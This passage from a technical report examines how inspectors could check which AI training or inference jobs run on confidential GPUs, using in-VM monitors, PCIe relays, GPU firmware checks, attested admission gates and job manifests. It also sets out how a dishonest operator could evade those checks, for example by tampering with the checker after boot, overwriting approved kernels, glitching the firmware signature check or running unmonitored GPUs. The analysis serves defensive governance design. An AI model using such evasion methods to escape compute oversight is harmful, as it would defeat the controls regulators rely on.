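Applying the rule takes very little of that time. For matrix multiplication, 41 checks on the arguments took about 0.04 microseconds. Most of the delay comes from passing control to the monitor, so an inspector could add simple tests to each launch with almost no extra delay.

Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb to let mutually untrusted applications share a GPU without reading or altering each other's data. Its validator does not check a kernel's purpose, so a forbidden training run that stays within its own memory would pass every test.

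An inspector could still reuse the structure. The monitor sees every kernel as it loads, so it could check the kernel's hash against an approved list, and Honeycomb's protected memory prevents approved kernels from being overwritten afterwards. However, checking kernels alone would reveal little about an AI job. In the neural-network programs that Mai and colleagues tested, matrix multiplication made up more than 70% of the instructions, and permitted and forbidden models can use the same library routines for it. The monitor would also have to hash the model and data as they passed to the GPU, which it could do because Honeycomb sends all transfers through trusted code.

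In their prototype, Mai and colleagues had not yet turned on memory encryption for the virtual machine that contains the driver, because they had difficulty attaching the GPU to it. They also relied on a protected connection to the GPU that the card does not provide by itself.

### Erebor: a monitor without the provider's help

In Erebor, Zhang and colleagues divide the operating system's privileged mode between a monitor and Linux. Only the monitor can execute the instructions that control memory and interrupts, so Linux has to call it to use them. Erebor does not use AMD's privilege levels or their equivalents, so it needs no changes to the cloud provider's hypervisor or paravisor.

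1. The virtual machine first boots only its firmware and the monitor, so the attestation report covers both.
2. The monitor scans a modified Linux kernel for the byte patterns of the reserved instructions and refuses to load it if it finds any.
3. Linux runs, but hardware memory protections stop it from touching the monitor or changing the maps of memory that enforce the separation.
4. A program that will handle private data declares its memory in advance and runs in a sandbox. Once the data arrives, the monitor kills the program if it makes an ordinary system call.
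5. Results leave only through the monitor, which encrypts them and pads them to a fixed length.

Zhang and colleagues built the prototype on Intel processors and ran five programs in it, including a language model with 5 GB of weights. The programs ran 4.5% to 13.2% slower than in an ordinary confidential virtual machine, with a geometric mean of 8.1%, and the language model slowed the most. Start-up took 11.5% to 52.7% longer because the sandbox reserves all its memory at the beginning. An empty call to the monitor took 1,224 processor cycles, or about 0.6 microseconds at the processor's 2.1 GHz base speed, while a call out to the host took 5,276 cycles. A checker inside the virtual machine could thus examine a submission in much less time than it would take to query a device outside.

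None of those programs used a GPU, since Zhang and colleagues excluded accelerators. Adding one would take considerable work because a sandboxed program can write only to private memory, while a confidential GPU reads its work from a staging buffer in shared memory. The monitor would have to copy the data there. The prototype also disables loadable kernel modules, the usual form of NVIDIA's Linux drivers. The full design would scan a module before loading it, but only for reserved instructions, so NVIDIA's driver could pass the scan and still give the session keys to any program that requested them.

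Zhang and colleagues designed Erebor for people who send private data, such as medical records or photographs, to an online service. The service runs in a confidential virtual machine, but its provider controls the software inside and could sell the data, so Erebor stops the software from sending it out. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider does the requested work correctly, partly because clients can compare its answers with those of other services. But an inspector is concerned that the customer may run the wrong job, and a sandbox that lets nothing out would keep that job secret.

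Erebor may be more useful if the inspector's checker takes the place of the untrusted service program and the customer's job takes the place of the private data. The sandbox would then stop the checker from sending out anything except the verdict. Zhang and colleagues contrast Erebor with two earlier systems, Veil and NestedSGX, which protect a program from the operating system around it but let the program send out whatever it reads. A checker in either system would be protected from the customer, but the customer would have to trust that the checker's code doesn't leak the job's data.

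### Safety checks in confidential AI services

Some companies now offer AI inference in which they cannot read the user's conversation. Gloria Z describes a pattern common to the published designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. The user's device checks the remote machine's attestation report, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside that machine. The company publishes records of its software releases or lets outsiders audit the code, so that the report can be matched to software people have examined.

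These services show that remote parties can check an inference machine's software before trusting it with data. Gloria Z proposes adding governance rules to the software they check. The software would send every prompt through a classifier that looks for misuse and block any other route to the model. It would send flagged conversations to a second private system, with its own privacy rules, which would decide what to do. It would also record the computing resources each run used and regularly add a summary to a log that nobody could alter unnoticed.

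This proposal sends more than a verdict out of the first machine. Flagged conversations go to another protected machine, and an auditor can see from the log how much computing took place. That is probably more than a customer would want to disclose about a secret model, but a regulator would need something like it to count computation. Judging misuse is also harder than checking a hash. A classifier can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one, and the attestation report shows only that the classifier ran.

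Inference suits this arrangement because the software changes slowly and many users ask for the same thing. Gloria Z argues that commercial demand for privacy would pay for much of the work, since companies need reproducible builds and complete measurements to sell the service anyway. Training has no such market, and a developer training a model on its own cluster does not need to prove to users that it cannot read their data.

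### Who has to trust whom

The customer has to accept a program that can read its entire job, but the customer can inspect the program's source code, confirm that the measured hash matches, and keep the session keys away from any device the customer doesn't control. The inspector has to trust the CPU maker as well as NVIDIA, because the check depends on the CPU isolating the checker and accurately reporting what it loaded. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines.

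This approach best suits a cloud tenant, because the tenant has no physical access to the server and the provider could supply the protected layer. The tenant would still need to keep its changeable code below that layer, where the checker could read it as it loaded.

The check is weaker when a developer has its own cluster, because the developer runs the host and the CPU's defences have to protect the inspector's checker from the machine's owner. Those defences were not designed to stop taps on the memory bus, which Gloria Z considers relatively easy for a state. Petrie and Aarne think such hardware may be good enough for domestic rules, which seems reasonable. Between rival states, a result produced on the inspected side's own machines would be worth little without other evidence.

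Some failures would be obvious and others would leave no trace in the checker's own records:

| What happens | What the inspector sees |
| --- | --- |
| The customer removes or edits the checker before boot | A different measurement, so the gate refuses the job |
| The checker rejects a permitted job | A refusal, and probably a complaint |
| The customer uses a setting that the measurement does not cover | A correct measurement and an ordinary verdict |
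| The customer takes over the operating system or the monitor after boot | A correct measurement and an ordinary verdict |
| The customer extracts a CPU's signing key | A valid report for software that may never have run |
| The customer starts a second machine without the checker | Nothing, unless a gate controls every GPU |

Measurements taken outside the virtual machine offer the best chance of noticing silent failures in the checker. If the checker reports inference while the GPU's supply current shows the regular dips of training, the inspector has a reason to look further. That comparison would not expose a customer who trained an approved model on forbidden data. To catch that, the inspector would have to find the flaw in the checker or hear about it from someone in the customer's organisation.

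## Running the check on a relay or in the GPU's firmware

A customer can attack a checker that runs inside their own virtual machine, but they have no such access to a relay on the PCIe link or to the GPU's firmware. Jobs cross the link encrypted, so a relay would have to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. It can do this only if the customer accepts it as one end of the encrypted session. The GPU already decrypts the job, so a check in its firmware needs no extra keys, but NVIDIA would have to write or sign it.

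### How a relay would handle a job

A relay would keep two encrypted sessions open, one with the customer's driver and one with the GPU. The following is a design sketch, not an existing product:

1. The relay sends the customer an attestation report of its own firmware, signed with a key built into the relay.
2. It checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report, runs the key exchange with the GPU and derives a set of 44 session keys.
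3. It runs a second key exchange with the customer's driver, which produces a different set of keys.
4. The driver encrypts the job as usual and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. When the GPU fetches a message, the relay holds it in its own memory, checks the tag and decrypts it.
5. The relay parses the message. If it contains kernel code, the relay hashes the code and records where in GPU memory it will go. If it is a launch, the relay looks up the code's address in those records.
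6. If the rule allows the message, the relay encrypts it with the GPU's key and the next number on the GPU's counter, then forwards it.
7. Results and completion signals return by the reverse route.

A gate without keys would probably stop a whole channel if it dropped a single transfer. The relay avoids this by keeping separate counters for its sessions with the driver and the GPU. When it refuses a launch, it advances the driver's counter and leaves the GPU's alone, so later messages still decrypt on both sides. The driver would still be waiting for a completion signal from the GPU, so the relay would have to send an error in the GPU's name, and a relay that can do that can also send false results.

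The customer could instead run the key exchange directly with the GPU and give the relay copies of the keys. The relay would decrypt a copy of each message and forward the original ciphertext, which halves the cryptographic work. It must never edit a message and encrypt it again under the same key and nonce, because reusing a nonce makes AES-GCM unsafe. It should either forward each message unchanged or stop the channel.

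The relay also needs enough memory to hold traffic while it decides. The H100's PCIe link carries up to about 64 GB a second in each direction, so at full speed each millisecond of delay requires

64 GB per second × 0.001 seconds = 64 MB

Parsing is harder than decrypting because NVIDIA has not published the format CUDA uses to launch GPU kernels. NVIDIA would have to give the inspector that format and any later changes to it.

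#### Routes around the relay

The relay can inspect what crosses the link, but not what happens in GPU memory afterwards. A customer could use an approved kernel to overwrite another approved kernel with forbidden code, and the relay's records would still show the approved hash. A relay could refuse any kernel that might write over code if it had a validator like the one Mai and colleagues built for Honeycomb, but someone would have to rebuild that validator for NVIDIA's machine code.

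Data can also arrive from another GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports 510 GB a second over NVLink between two B300 GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, compared with a maximum of about 34 GB a second into a B300 over PCIe in confidential mode. Every GPU in a connected group needs a relay, because a customer could otherwise load forbidden code onto a GPU without one and copy it to the others.

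The inspector must also know which GPUs belong to the group. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the host's software uses the NVLink switches to divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. The customer's attestation evidence does not cover that software or the routing tables it sets, so an inspector relying on the same evidence could not confirm the grouping either.

### Why the customer's software would reject a relay today

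The driver is designed to exchange keys with a GPU whose certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's root certificate. Under SPDM, the device signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. A relay could pass on the GPU's genuine certificates but could not produce the signature. The GPU's identity is based on a key fused into the chip, and Gu and colleagues found evidence that only SEC2 can use that key. If the relay presented its own certificate, the check would fail because the chain would not end at NVIDIA's root certificate. The software cannot distinguish an authorised relay from an attacker in the same position.

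Getting the GPU to accept a relay is probably easier. In Gu and colleagues' account, the driver checks the GPU's identity, and nothing suggests that the GPU checks the driver's. If it doesn't, a relay could open a session as any driver does. But a customer could also avoid the relay by moving the GPU to an unmonitored slot, where it would accept an ordinary driver. To prevent this, the inspector would have to seal the GPU and the relay together, or persuade NVIDIA to make GPUs that accept sessions only from a certified relay.

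On the customer's side, three things would have to change:

- The driver would have to accept certificates from whoever certifies relays. The code that opens the session is in NVIDIA's open-source driver, so a third party could write this change. The closed CUDA driver gets its keys from the open one and might need no change.
- The customer's verifier would have to compare the relay's measurements with published reference values, as it does for the GPU.
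- The relay would have to pass on the GPU's attestation report. The customer could confirm that a genuine GPU had signed it, but would have to trust the relay that the second session ends at that GPU.

Trusted I/O would add another obstacle. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the device before the virtual machine accepts it, so Intel or AMD would also have to support the relay.

### Moving the driver into the relay

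*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes a different arrangement, HETEE, which avoids the GPU's key exchange. A separate computer on the PCIe fabric, called the security controller, controls access to a group of accelerators. It has its own processor, memory and disk, and runs a customised Linux with the ordinary accelerator driver and CUDA. It handles encryption and attestation for the data owner. It also controls the PCIe switch, so it can move an accelerator between a secure group and the ordinary servers.

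The customer would send its job to the controller, which would decrypt and launch it. An inspector's checker on the controller would see ordinary CUDA calls instead of undocumented launch commands, and the GPU would not need a confidential mode. HETEE is meant to protect the data from the host, so the inspection would have to be added.

The drawback is that the controller, the only unit the customer has to trust, contains an operating system, NVIDIA's driver and CUDA, and a flaw in any of them could expose the job. Unless the accelerators encrypted their connection to the controller, it would carry plaintext and need physical protection. The designers built a proof of concept on a development board with a Xilinx programmable chip, which falls far short of what feeding a modern GPU would require.

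### The flexHEG interlock

The interlock in the flexHEG design also sits on the data path. It reads plaintext inside the enclosure it shares with the accelerator and generates its own keys for whatever leaves, so it does not have to join an existing encrypted session between a driver and a GPU.

Petrie and Aarne consider four positions for the check: on the accelerator's die, on a small chip beside the die, in the memory, or in a separate relay or switch. The closer the check is to the compute cores, the more traffic it must handle. An H100 moves about 3,000 GB a second to and from its memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. For a retrofit, they favour running the check on the network card, which operators can replace and which already contains encryption hardware. Current cards handle up to 100 GB a second.

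#### Controlling who can talk to whom

Before a job starts, the operator declares which accelerators will communicate. Each interlock then requests permission and its partners' public keys from an outside governance system, or looks up those keys in a local table. It sends its session key only to approved partners, so the same procedure can restrict a training run to a fixed set of chips.

Using one key per sender suits AI jobs, which often send the same data to many chips. But every recipient holds the sender's key, so an attacker who broke into one interlock could read traffic from every accelerator that sends to it and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a hash of its past messages with its private key, which the recipients do not have.

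The same position lets the interlocks count the computation behind a model, even when a developer spreads the work over many chips:

1. Each accelerator starts with empty memory, and its interlock creates a new random identifier with a count of zero.
2. The interlock counts the operations that its accelerator performs.
3. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its table of identifiers and counts.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new identifiers to its own table. For an identifier that it already has, it keeps the higher count.

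Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A. A single running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and give 5,000. The table has separate entries for A (2,000) and B (1,000), so it gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the table would take about 30 MB.

A developer could still disguise the output of one run as fresh training data for the next. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock hash all outside data, and that the cluster accept the data only if an auditor has inspected it or it is several months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 operations through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

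These advantages depend on the enclosure and on the data inside it being unencrypted. If an operator used an interlock as the network card of a server whose H100s run in confidential mode, software in the virtual machine would encrypt network data before it reached the card. The card would not be on the path between the CPU and the GPU, so it could not inspect GPU kernels. Counting operations would also be harder, because confidential mode turns off the performance counters. The interlock could control which machines communicate, but it would need the customer's network keys to do more.

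### The same keys for code and data

A relay that completes its own key exchange with the GPU obtains the shared secret, and with it all 44 session keys. It could read the customer's weights, training data and results even if the rule concerned only the program.

The customer can disclose less by running the exchange and handing over only selected keys. Each key protects traffic in one direction. In the list that Gu and colleagues extracted from NVIDIA's driver, 24 of the 44 keys protect traffic to the GPU and 20 protect traffic from it. The customer could withhold those 20, which protect results and training checkpoints. Some output would still leak, because many inference servers copy a conversation's stored state out of the GPU and later copy it back in.

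The 24 inbound keys are hard to divide further, because all channels on one copy engine share its keys. If, as Gu and colleagues infer, kernel code takes the same path as data, a key that lets an inspector read the program also lets it read the weights and inputs.

The eight copy engines have different keys, so the CUDA driver could reserve one engine for code and use the other seven for data, and the customer could give the inspector only the code engine's inbound key. The customer would then disclose much less, but a dishonest customer could send a forbidden program through a data engine, where the inspector could not read it. The customer also controls the operating system's drivers, which have their own inbound keys, so an inspector who doesn't trust the customer has to monitor every route.

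#### What separate keys would require

To let an inspector check programs without reading data, the GPU would have to enforce the separation. The requirements would be roughly these:

1. The driver and the GPU derive a command key and a data key from their shared secret, and the inspector receives only the command key.
2. The GPU accepts kernel code, arguments and launch descriptors only under the command key.
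3. The GPU prevents data transfers and running kernels from writing to memory that holds code.
4. Each command also carries a signature made with a third key, which the inspector does not hold, so that it can read commands but not forge them.
5. The driver stops putting small copies of data in the pushbuffer, as CUDA did on the older A40.

SEC2 already has separate encryption and signing keys, which are a starting point for meeting the fourth requirement. The second and third need changes to NVIDIA's firmware or hardware, which a relay's maker cannot make.

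Even with only the command key, an inspector could learn much of a model's architecture, which some developers guard closely, from matrix sizes and kernel order. Separate keys for commands and data would also not help with a rule about training data, since the inspector would need the data key to check it.

### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of AES-GCM on an H100 in 8-bit operations. AES with a 256-bit key takes about 50 operations per byte (14 rounds of about four operations each), and the authentication tag adds about 25. For the full speed of the PCIe link, counting both directions:

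128 × 10^9 bytes per second × 75 operations per byte = 9.6 × 10^12 operations per second

9.6 × 10^12 ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 0.5% of the H100's 8-bit throughput

Their report gives the same 0.5%, but its printed formula uses the memory bandwidth of 3,000 GB a second, which would give 11%. The 0.5% result matches the PCIe figure, so the error appears to be in the formula.

A relay with two sessions decrypts and re-encrypts each byte, which takes about 1% of an H100's compute, or 1.9 × 10^13 operations a second. That is far too much for software on a small processor, so the relay would need dedicated encryption circuits.

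Such hardware made a large difference in Yin and Wang's tests. Confidential transfers fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB a second when they disabled the CPU's built-in encryption instructions, but by only 3.4% when they disabled just the newest and widest of those instructions. So with reasonable hardware, something other than encryption speed limits the transfers.

#### How much confidential mode already slows jobs

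Any delay from a relay would add to the delay from confidential mode. Three sets of measurements cover language-model inference, all from companies with a commercial interest in confidential GPUs. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested the H100 and H200 for Phala in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Yin and Wang, also of Phala, tested Blackwell GPUs in May 2026. Asad and Grunseid published tests for the vendor Confidential.ai in June 2026, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

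| Measurement | Hardware | Workload | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | H100, H200 | Answering requests with models of 8, 14 and 70 billion parameters | Under 7% for most requests; near zero for the largest model on the H100 |
| Yin and Wang, May 2026 | B300 | Serving language models | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | B200 | Serving language models | 1–3% with a well-configured system; 30–40% with standard software |

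Confidential mode hardly slows the computation itself. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. An ordinary program could send 55 GB a second to the B300 with confidential mode off and 11 GB a second with it on. Each transfer also has a fixed delay, which they put at about 330 microseconds, and transfers from one program mostly run one at a time.

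Serving software makes many small transfers and expects them to overlap, so its settings strongly affect speed. Turning off one scheduling feature recovered 57% of the lost speed in one of Yin and Wang's tests. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the pattern fits Asad and Grunseid's finding that most of the 30–40% loss is avoidable.

In one profile, 1,138 small copy operations accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added. If a relay delayed each of them by 100 microseconds, the job would take about another tenth of a second:

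1,138 × 100 microseconds ≈ 0.11 seconds

An inspector could therefore reduce a relay's overhead more by batching small transfers than by speeding up encryption. Training could slow down less if most of its traffic stays between GPUs, though Asad and Grunseid report that encrypting NVLink traffic also adds overhead, which grows with the share of time a job spends exchanging data. No one appears to have measured a relay on a confidential GPU.

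### A check inside the GPU

A check in the GPU's firmware would not require the customer to trust another component with its data, because the customer already relies on that firmware. No session keys would leave the virtual machine, and nothing would need to be encrypted a second time. The check would also be harder to bypass than one on a relay, since the GPU cannot run without its firmware.

The chip has processors that could do the work. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and that the GSP has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. An admission check might run like this:

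1. A copy engine decrypts a kernel's code into the protected region.
2. The firmware hashes the code and looks it up in the inspector's list.
3. If the code is on the list, the firmware blocks further writes to that memory.
4. At each launch, the firmware confirms that the descriptor points to approved code.

The fourth step depends on which unit handles launches. The GSP communicates only with the operating system's driver, which CUDA bypasses when it launches kernels. SEC2 probably has a role in CUDA launches, because CUDA fetches keys for SEC2. On the UVM driver's path, though, SEC2 sets up the channels and later launches proceed without it. If CUDA works the same way, a check in SEC2 would not cover the launches themselves, and NVIDIA would have to route every launch through a unit that could inspect it.

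The third step has a similar problem. The customer's UVM driver sends the commands that update the GPU's page tables, so a dishonest customer could map protected code a second time at a writable address. The firmware has to take control of the page tables before it can guarantee that the code stays unchanged.

#### Graviton: enforcement in the command processor

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed protected execution on GPUs about five years before NVIDIA sold it, and its design gave the GPU this control. It put enforcement in the command processor, the unit that fetches commands from every channel and passes them to the compute and copy engines. Channels are the only way to submit work to the GPU, so every launch passes through that unit.

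In Graviton, the customer's software runs in a protected area of the CPU and opens an encrypted session with the GPU's command processor. The GPU driver and the rest of the host are untrusted. The driver still manages memory allocation, but it must send page-table changes to the command processor instead of making them directly. The command processor records which customer owns each piece of memory, rejects requests that would expose it to anyone else, and clears it after use.

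NVIDIA's design instead trusts the driver in the customer's virtual machine. Graviton's assumption suits an inspector better, because the customer is the suspect and controls that driver. But Graviton is designed to protect the customer, and it checks who owns memory rather than what a program does. To perform an admission check, it would also need a list of approved hashes and a rule that nobody, including the owner, can write to approved code.

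Volos and colleagues expected the hardware changes to be modest because they changed only peripheral units, such as the command processor, and left the compute cores and memory controller alone. They could not alter a real GPU, so they emulated the new features on NVIDIA Titan cards with open-source drivers, using interrupts to the host. Machine-learning benchmarks ran 17–33% slower, mainly because of the time spent encrypting launch commands and data. The experiment supports the interface design but cannot show how fast a real command processor would hash and check code.

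#### What the firmware's signer gains

NVIDIA signs the GPU's firmware, so it could already write code that reads or blocks a customer's work. An official check would give NVIDIA an accepted reason to do so. The firmware would also receive a list of rules from outside and send out a verdict. Customers would have to trust that it sends nothing else, and that whoever is allowed to update it does not use it for another purpose.

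A valid attestation report proves that the GPU is running NVIDIA's code, but the source is closed, so the customer can't use the report to check what the code does. Petrie and Aarne argue that auditors would similarly find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to verify than a small, open processor built for the purpose. NVIDIA could reduce the problem by letting auditors read the source and rebuild the firmware image themselves.

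The inspector would have to guard against old firmware as well as altered firmware. The GSP's firmware ships with the driver, which runs in the customer's virtual machine, so the customer chooses which signed version to load and could pick one from before the check existed. Some chips prevent this by storing a minimum version number and refusing to load anything older. Otherwise, the inspector would have to examine the firmware measurements before each job.

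A developer with its own cluster could also attack the signature check physically. Petrie and Aarne describe an attacker who replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage while the chip verifies the signature. On a chip without defences against this, the verification can wrongly succeed. The attacker needs physical access to each GPU, so a cloud tenant could not do it, and a firm that owned thousands of GPUs would have to repeat it on every one it wanted to free from the check.

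## Admitting jobs on attested evidence

A gate can admit a job it cannot read if hardware or software that the inspector trusts has signed reports about that job. The customer presents the reports, the gate compares them with an approved list, and it releases the GPU, a key or a licence only if they match. Only the customer's virtual machine and the GPU hold the session keys, so the inspector does not see the job's code, model or data in transit.

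### What the gate withholds

The NIST draft by Bartock and colleagues contains a working example of release on attested evidence. A small model predicts diabetes risk from patient records inside an Intel confidential virtual machine on Microsoft Azure. The model arrives encrypted, and the program that runs it has to earn the key:

1. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key. It asks the CPU for an attestation report that includes the public key.
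2. Intel's online verification service checks the report and returns a token that also contains the public key.
3. The program sends the token to a key broker, a service that applies the model owner's release rules, and asks for the decryption key.
4. The broker compares the token with its rules. If they match, it requests the key from a separate key store, which applies its own rules.
5. The broker encrypts the key so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The program then decrypts the model and runs it.

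Putting the public key in the report ties the reply to the machine that requested it. Someone who copied the token to another machine could make the request but could not read the reply.

Here the model's owner withholds the key to protect its model from an unknown machine. Under a governance rule, the customer usually owns the model and can decrypt it anyway, so withholding the key would not stop the job. The gate has to withhold something the customer cannot get elsewhere, such as the GPU or a licence that the GPU's firmware requires. A decryption key would work only if someone else owned part of the job, for example a company that licensed its model to the customer.

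The draft's sample rules also show that a successful key release can mean little. According to the text, the broker releases the key only to a machine that uses Intel's technology and has up-to-date firmware. However, the printed policy file sets the firmware check to "false" and lists no hash of the program. By that policy alone, any program in an Intel confidential virtual machine would qualify. The policy is only a demonstration, and Bartock and colleagues write elsewhere that a policy may require a specific approved version of a model. An inspector would still need to check the policy file as carefully as the cryptography.

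### One admission, from report to verdict

Suppose a cloud tenant wants to fine-tune a language model on one H100, under a rule that lists approved programs, starting models and datasets. The tenant's virtual machine boots from a locked image that contains the inspector's checker. An admission could go as follows:

1. The gate sends the virtual machine a random number that it has never used before.
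2. It connects the GPU for a trial period of two minutes, because the virtual machine can request the GPU's report only once it has a GPU.
3. The checker obtains the GPU's report. It then hashes the program, the starting model and the dataset, and lists the hashes in a manifest, a file that describes everything the job will use.
4. The checker hashes the random number, the GPU's report and the manifest together, and the CPU includes the result in its own signed report.
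5. The virtual machine sends both reports and the manifest to the gate, which makes the checks in the table below.
6. If every check passes, the verdict is "admit" and the GPU stays connected under a licence that expires after a day. Otherwise the gate cuts the link.

| Question | Evidence | Passes if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the answer new? | The random number, hashed into the CPU's report | It is the number the gate just sent |
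| Is the CPU genuine and patched? | Signature and firmware version in the CPU's report | The signature leads back to the CPU maker, and the version is recent enough |
| Did the machine boot from an approved image? | Launch measurement in the CPU's report | The inspector's list contains it |
| Is the GPU genuine and in confidential mode? | The GPU's report | Its records match NVIDIA's reference values |
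| Is it the GPU behind this gate? | The GPU's identity certificate | It matches the inspector's record for that slot |
| Does the job comply? | Hashes in the manifest | The lists contain all three |

If the tenant substitutes a forbidden dataset, the checker computes a hash that is not on the list, and the gate refuses the job. If the tenant edits the checker to report the old hash, the launch measurement changes. A report saved from an earlier permitted job contains the wrong random number. These pieces are tied together because, according to ANSSI, a genuine report by itself proves only that a protected environment exists somewhere, and an attacker could replay it or send it from compromised code.

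The tenant could compute during the trial period, but an H100 can perform at most about 2.4 × 10^17 operations in two minutes. A limit on repeated trials would keep the total negligible.

The inspector also has to connect each approved hash to reviewed source code. Rebuilding the file from source would do this, but Gloria Z notes that fully reproducible builds are uncommon. The usual alternative is a trusted build service that signs a statement of which source it compiled. A customer unwilling to show its source to the inspector could show it to an independent reviewer, and the inspector could accept the reviewer's approval of the resulting hash.

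Licences also need a rule for patches. Gloria Z wants auditors to treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists. Applied strictly, that would stop a month-long training run on the day a CPU maker published an update. A grace period would let the run reach a checkpoint but leave the known flaw open until then.

### What the H100's report covers

The 64 records in an H100's attestation report cover firmware and configuration but not the customer's GPU kernels. The format has no obvious place for them, because NVIDIA publishes the allowed values before a customer writes its job, and a record containing a hash of that job would fail the comparison. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings should therefore produce matching measurements even if one is training a forbidden model and the other is idle.

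An inspector can still use the report to confirm that the GPU is a real H100, that confidential mode is on, and that NVIDIA released its firmware. Evidence about the job itself has to come from the virtual machine, as in the example above, or from a manifest that the accelerator enforces.

### Graphcore's job manifest

Microsoft and the chip maker Graphcore built an accelerator whose attestation report does cover the job. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes the design and a prototype. Vaswani and Volos had earlier worked on Graviton, the proposal to put enforcement in a GPU's command processor.

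Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) has 1,472 small cores, each with its own on-chip memory. The compiler decides in advance what every core does, which memory it uses and when it communicates, so the compiled file defines the whole flow of the computation. On a GPU, the driver controls the job as it runs, launching kernels one after another, so no single file's hash would identify the job.

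Several parties who do not trust each other, or the server's owner, can train a model together:

1. The model's developer compiles the training script into a binary for each IPU and a job manifest, and encrypts the binaries. The manifest contains a hash of each binary and a schedule of the keys that each data stream needs.
2. The data providers encrypt their data with their own keys, and everyone uploads ciphertext to the server.
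3. A security chip on the IPU's board wipes the IPU's memory, shuts out the host and signs a report. The report covers the IPU's settings, the small program that will load the binaries, the manifest, and the certificates of all the parties.
4. Each party checks the report, then sends its keys to the security chip in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The loader fetches the binary, and engines on the IPU decrypt it. The cores hash the result, and the security chip stops the job if the hash differs from the one in the manifest.
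6. The IPU encrypts checkpoints and the finished model before they leave.

Nobody has to trust a CPU in this arrangement. All the parties review the script, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same manifest.

In the prototype, training the image classifier ResNet-110 took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without it, a difference of 3%. The smallest model took 58% longer. Vaswani and colleagues attribute 96% of the overhead to starting and ending the protected mode, and only 4% to encryption while the job ran. If that split applies to ResNet-110, the fixed cost was about

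0.96 × (1,123 − 1,089) ≈ 33 seconds

which would be about 0.001% of a month-long run. The protected and unprotected runs produced models of the same accuracy.

These figures do not include hashing the binary after decryption, the feature an inspector would need most. The prototype's loader did not yet do this, so nothing connected the manifest in the report to the code that ran. The software also supported only one IPU and could not resume securely from a checkpoint. Vaswani and colleagues write that significant work remained before production.

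Other demonstrations are also small. The diabetes example in the NIST draft demonstrates key release for a simple regression model. According to Gloria Z, research on verification protocols has used small models inside a CPU's protected area and has yet to test frontier models and production systems. The private AI services described earlier run at commercial scale but do not prove how their models were trained.

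#### How far the manifest would serve an inspector

A manifest would fix one problem with the simple disclosure rule discussed earlier, that a customer could hand over one program and run another. The inspector could review the script, compile it and check that the signed report contains the same manifest, without seeing any weights or data.

The manifest lists the data streams but does not identify the data in them. The report records which party supplies each stream, and each party remains responsible for what it sends. A rule that a job may use only data from approved providers would therefore be enforceable if the providers encrypt the data themselves, but a rule about the customer's own dataset would not. The inspector could ask for a script that hashes its inputs and stops if they differ from a published value, since the manifest would then also cover that test.

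The starting weights also arrive as an encrypted stream. The report shows whether a run resumes from one of its own checkpoints, but a customer could use the finished model from one run as the starting weights of the next, and the second run would look new. Enforcing a limit on total training would require a separate record of where the weights came from.

The design offers a way to refuse work without reading it. Before a run can start, every listed party has to send the security chip a secret random number, and the chip combines these numbers into the key that protects checkpoints. An inspector could join as a party that supplies a number but no data. It could then block a run from starting or resuming from a checkpoint, but it could not work out the key from its own number alone. The customer could leave the inspector off the list, so a gate or the security chip would have to reject any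 job that didn't list the inspector.

### Other evidence about the computation

The IPU's compiler produces a complete description of the job as a by-product of compiling it. For other accelerators, Petrie and Aarne propose that developers either declare the computation or use software that permits only certain computations.

#### Declared compute graphs

A compute graph lists a job's operations and the blocks of data that each one reads and produces. With a static declaration, the developer supplies the whole graph for the checker to analyse before the job starts, and the checker then confirms that the job follows it. With a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as it happens, and the checker periodically examines the growing record.

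Static declarations suit admission better because they allow a verdict before the job runs. They work for jobs whose steps do not depend on the data, such as running a dense neural network a fixed number of times. A mixture-of-experts model routes each piece of input through different parts of the network depending on its content, so a standard static graph cannot describe the route in advance.

Rice's theorem also limits the checking of programs with loops and branches, because it implies that no general method can work out from a program's text how it will behave in every case. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how much this matters for accelerator workloads, which mostly apply simple operations to large blocks of numbers. A checker could also refuse any program it could not analyse. Dynamic declarations avoid the problem by recording the operations that took place, but the checker then approves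 a job piece by piece and may find a violation only after weeks of training.

PyTorch, which many developers use to write their models, and CUDA Graphs already produce static graphs, and Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting them. On an H100 in confidential mode, though, the declaration would come from the customer's virtual machine. A device outside could not compare it with the kernels crossing the link, so measured software inside would have to do so.

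#### Restricted frameworks

A restricted framework is the only software through which the developer can reach the accelerator. It can leave out functions that a rule forbids, such as data-dependent loops. It can also require the developer to enter a model's dimensions, so a limit on model size is trivial to check.

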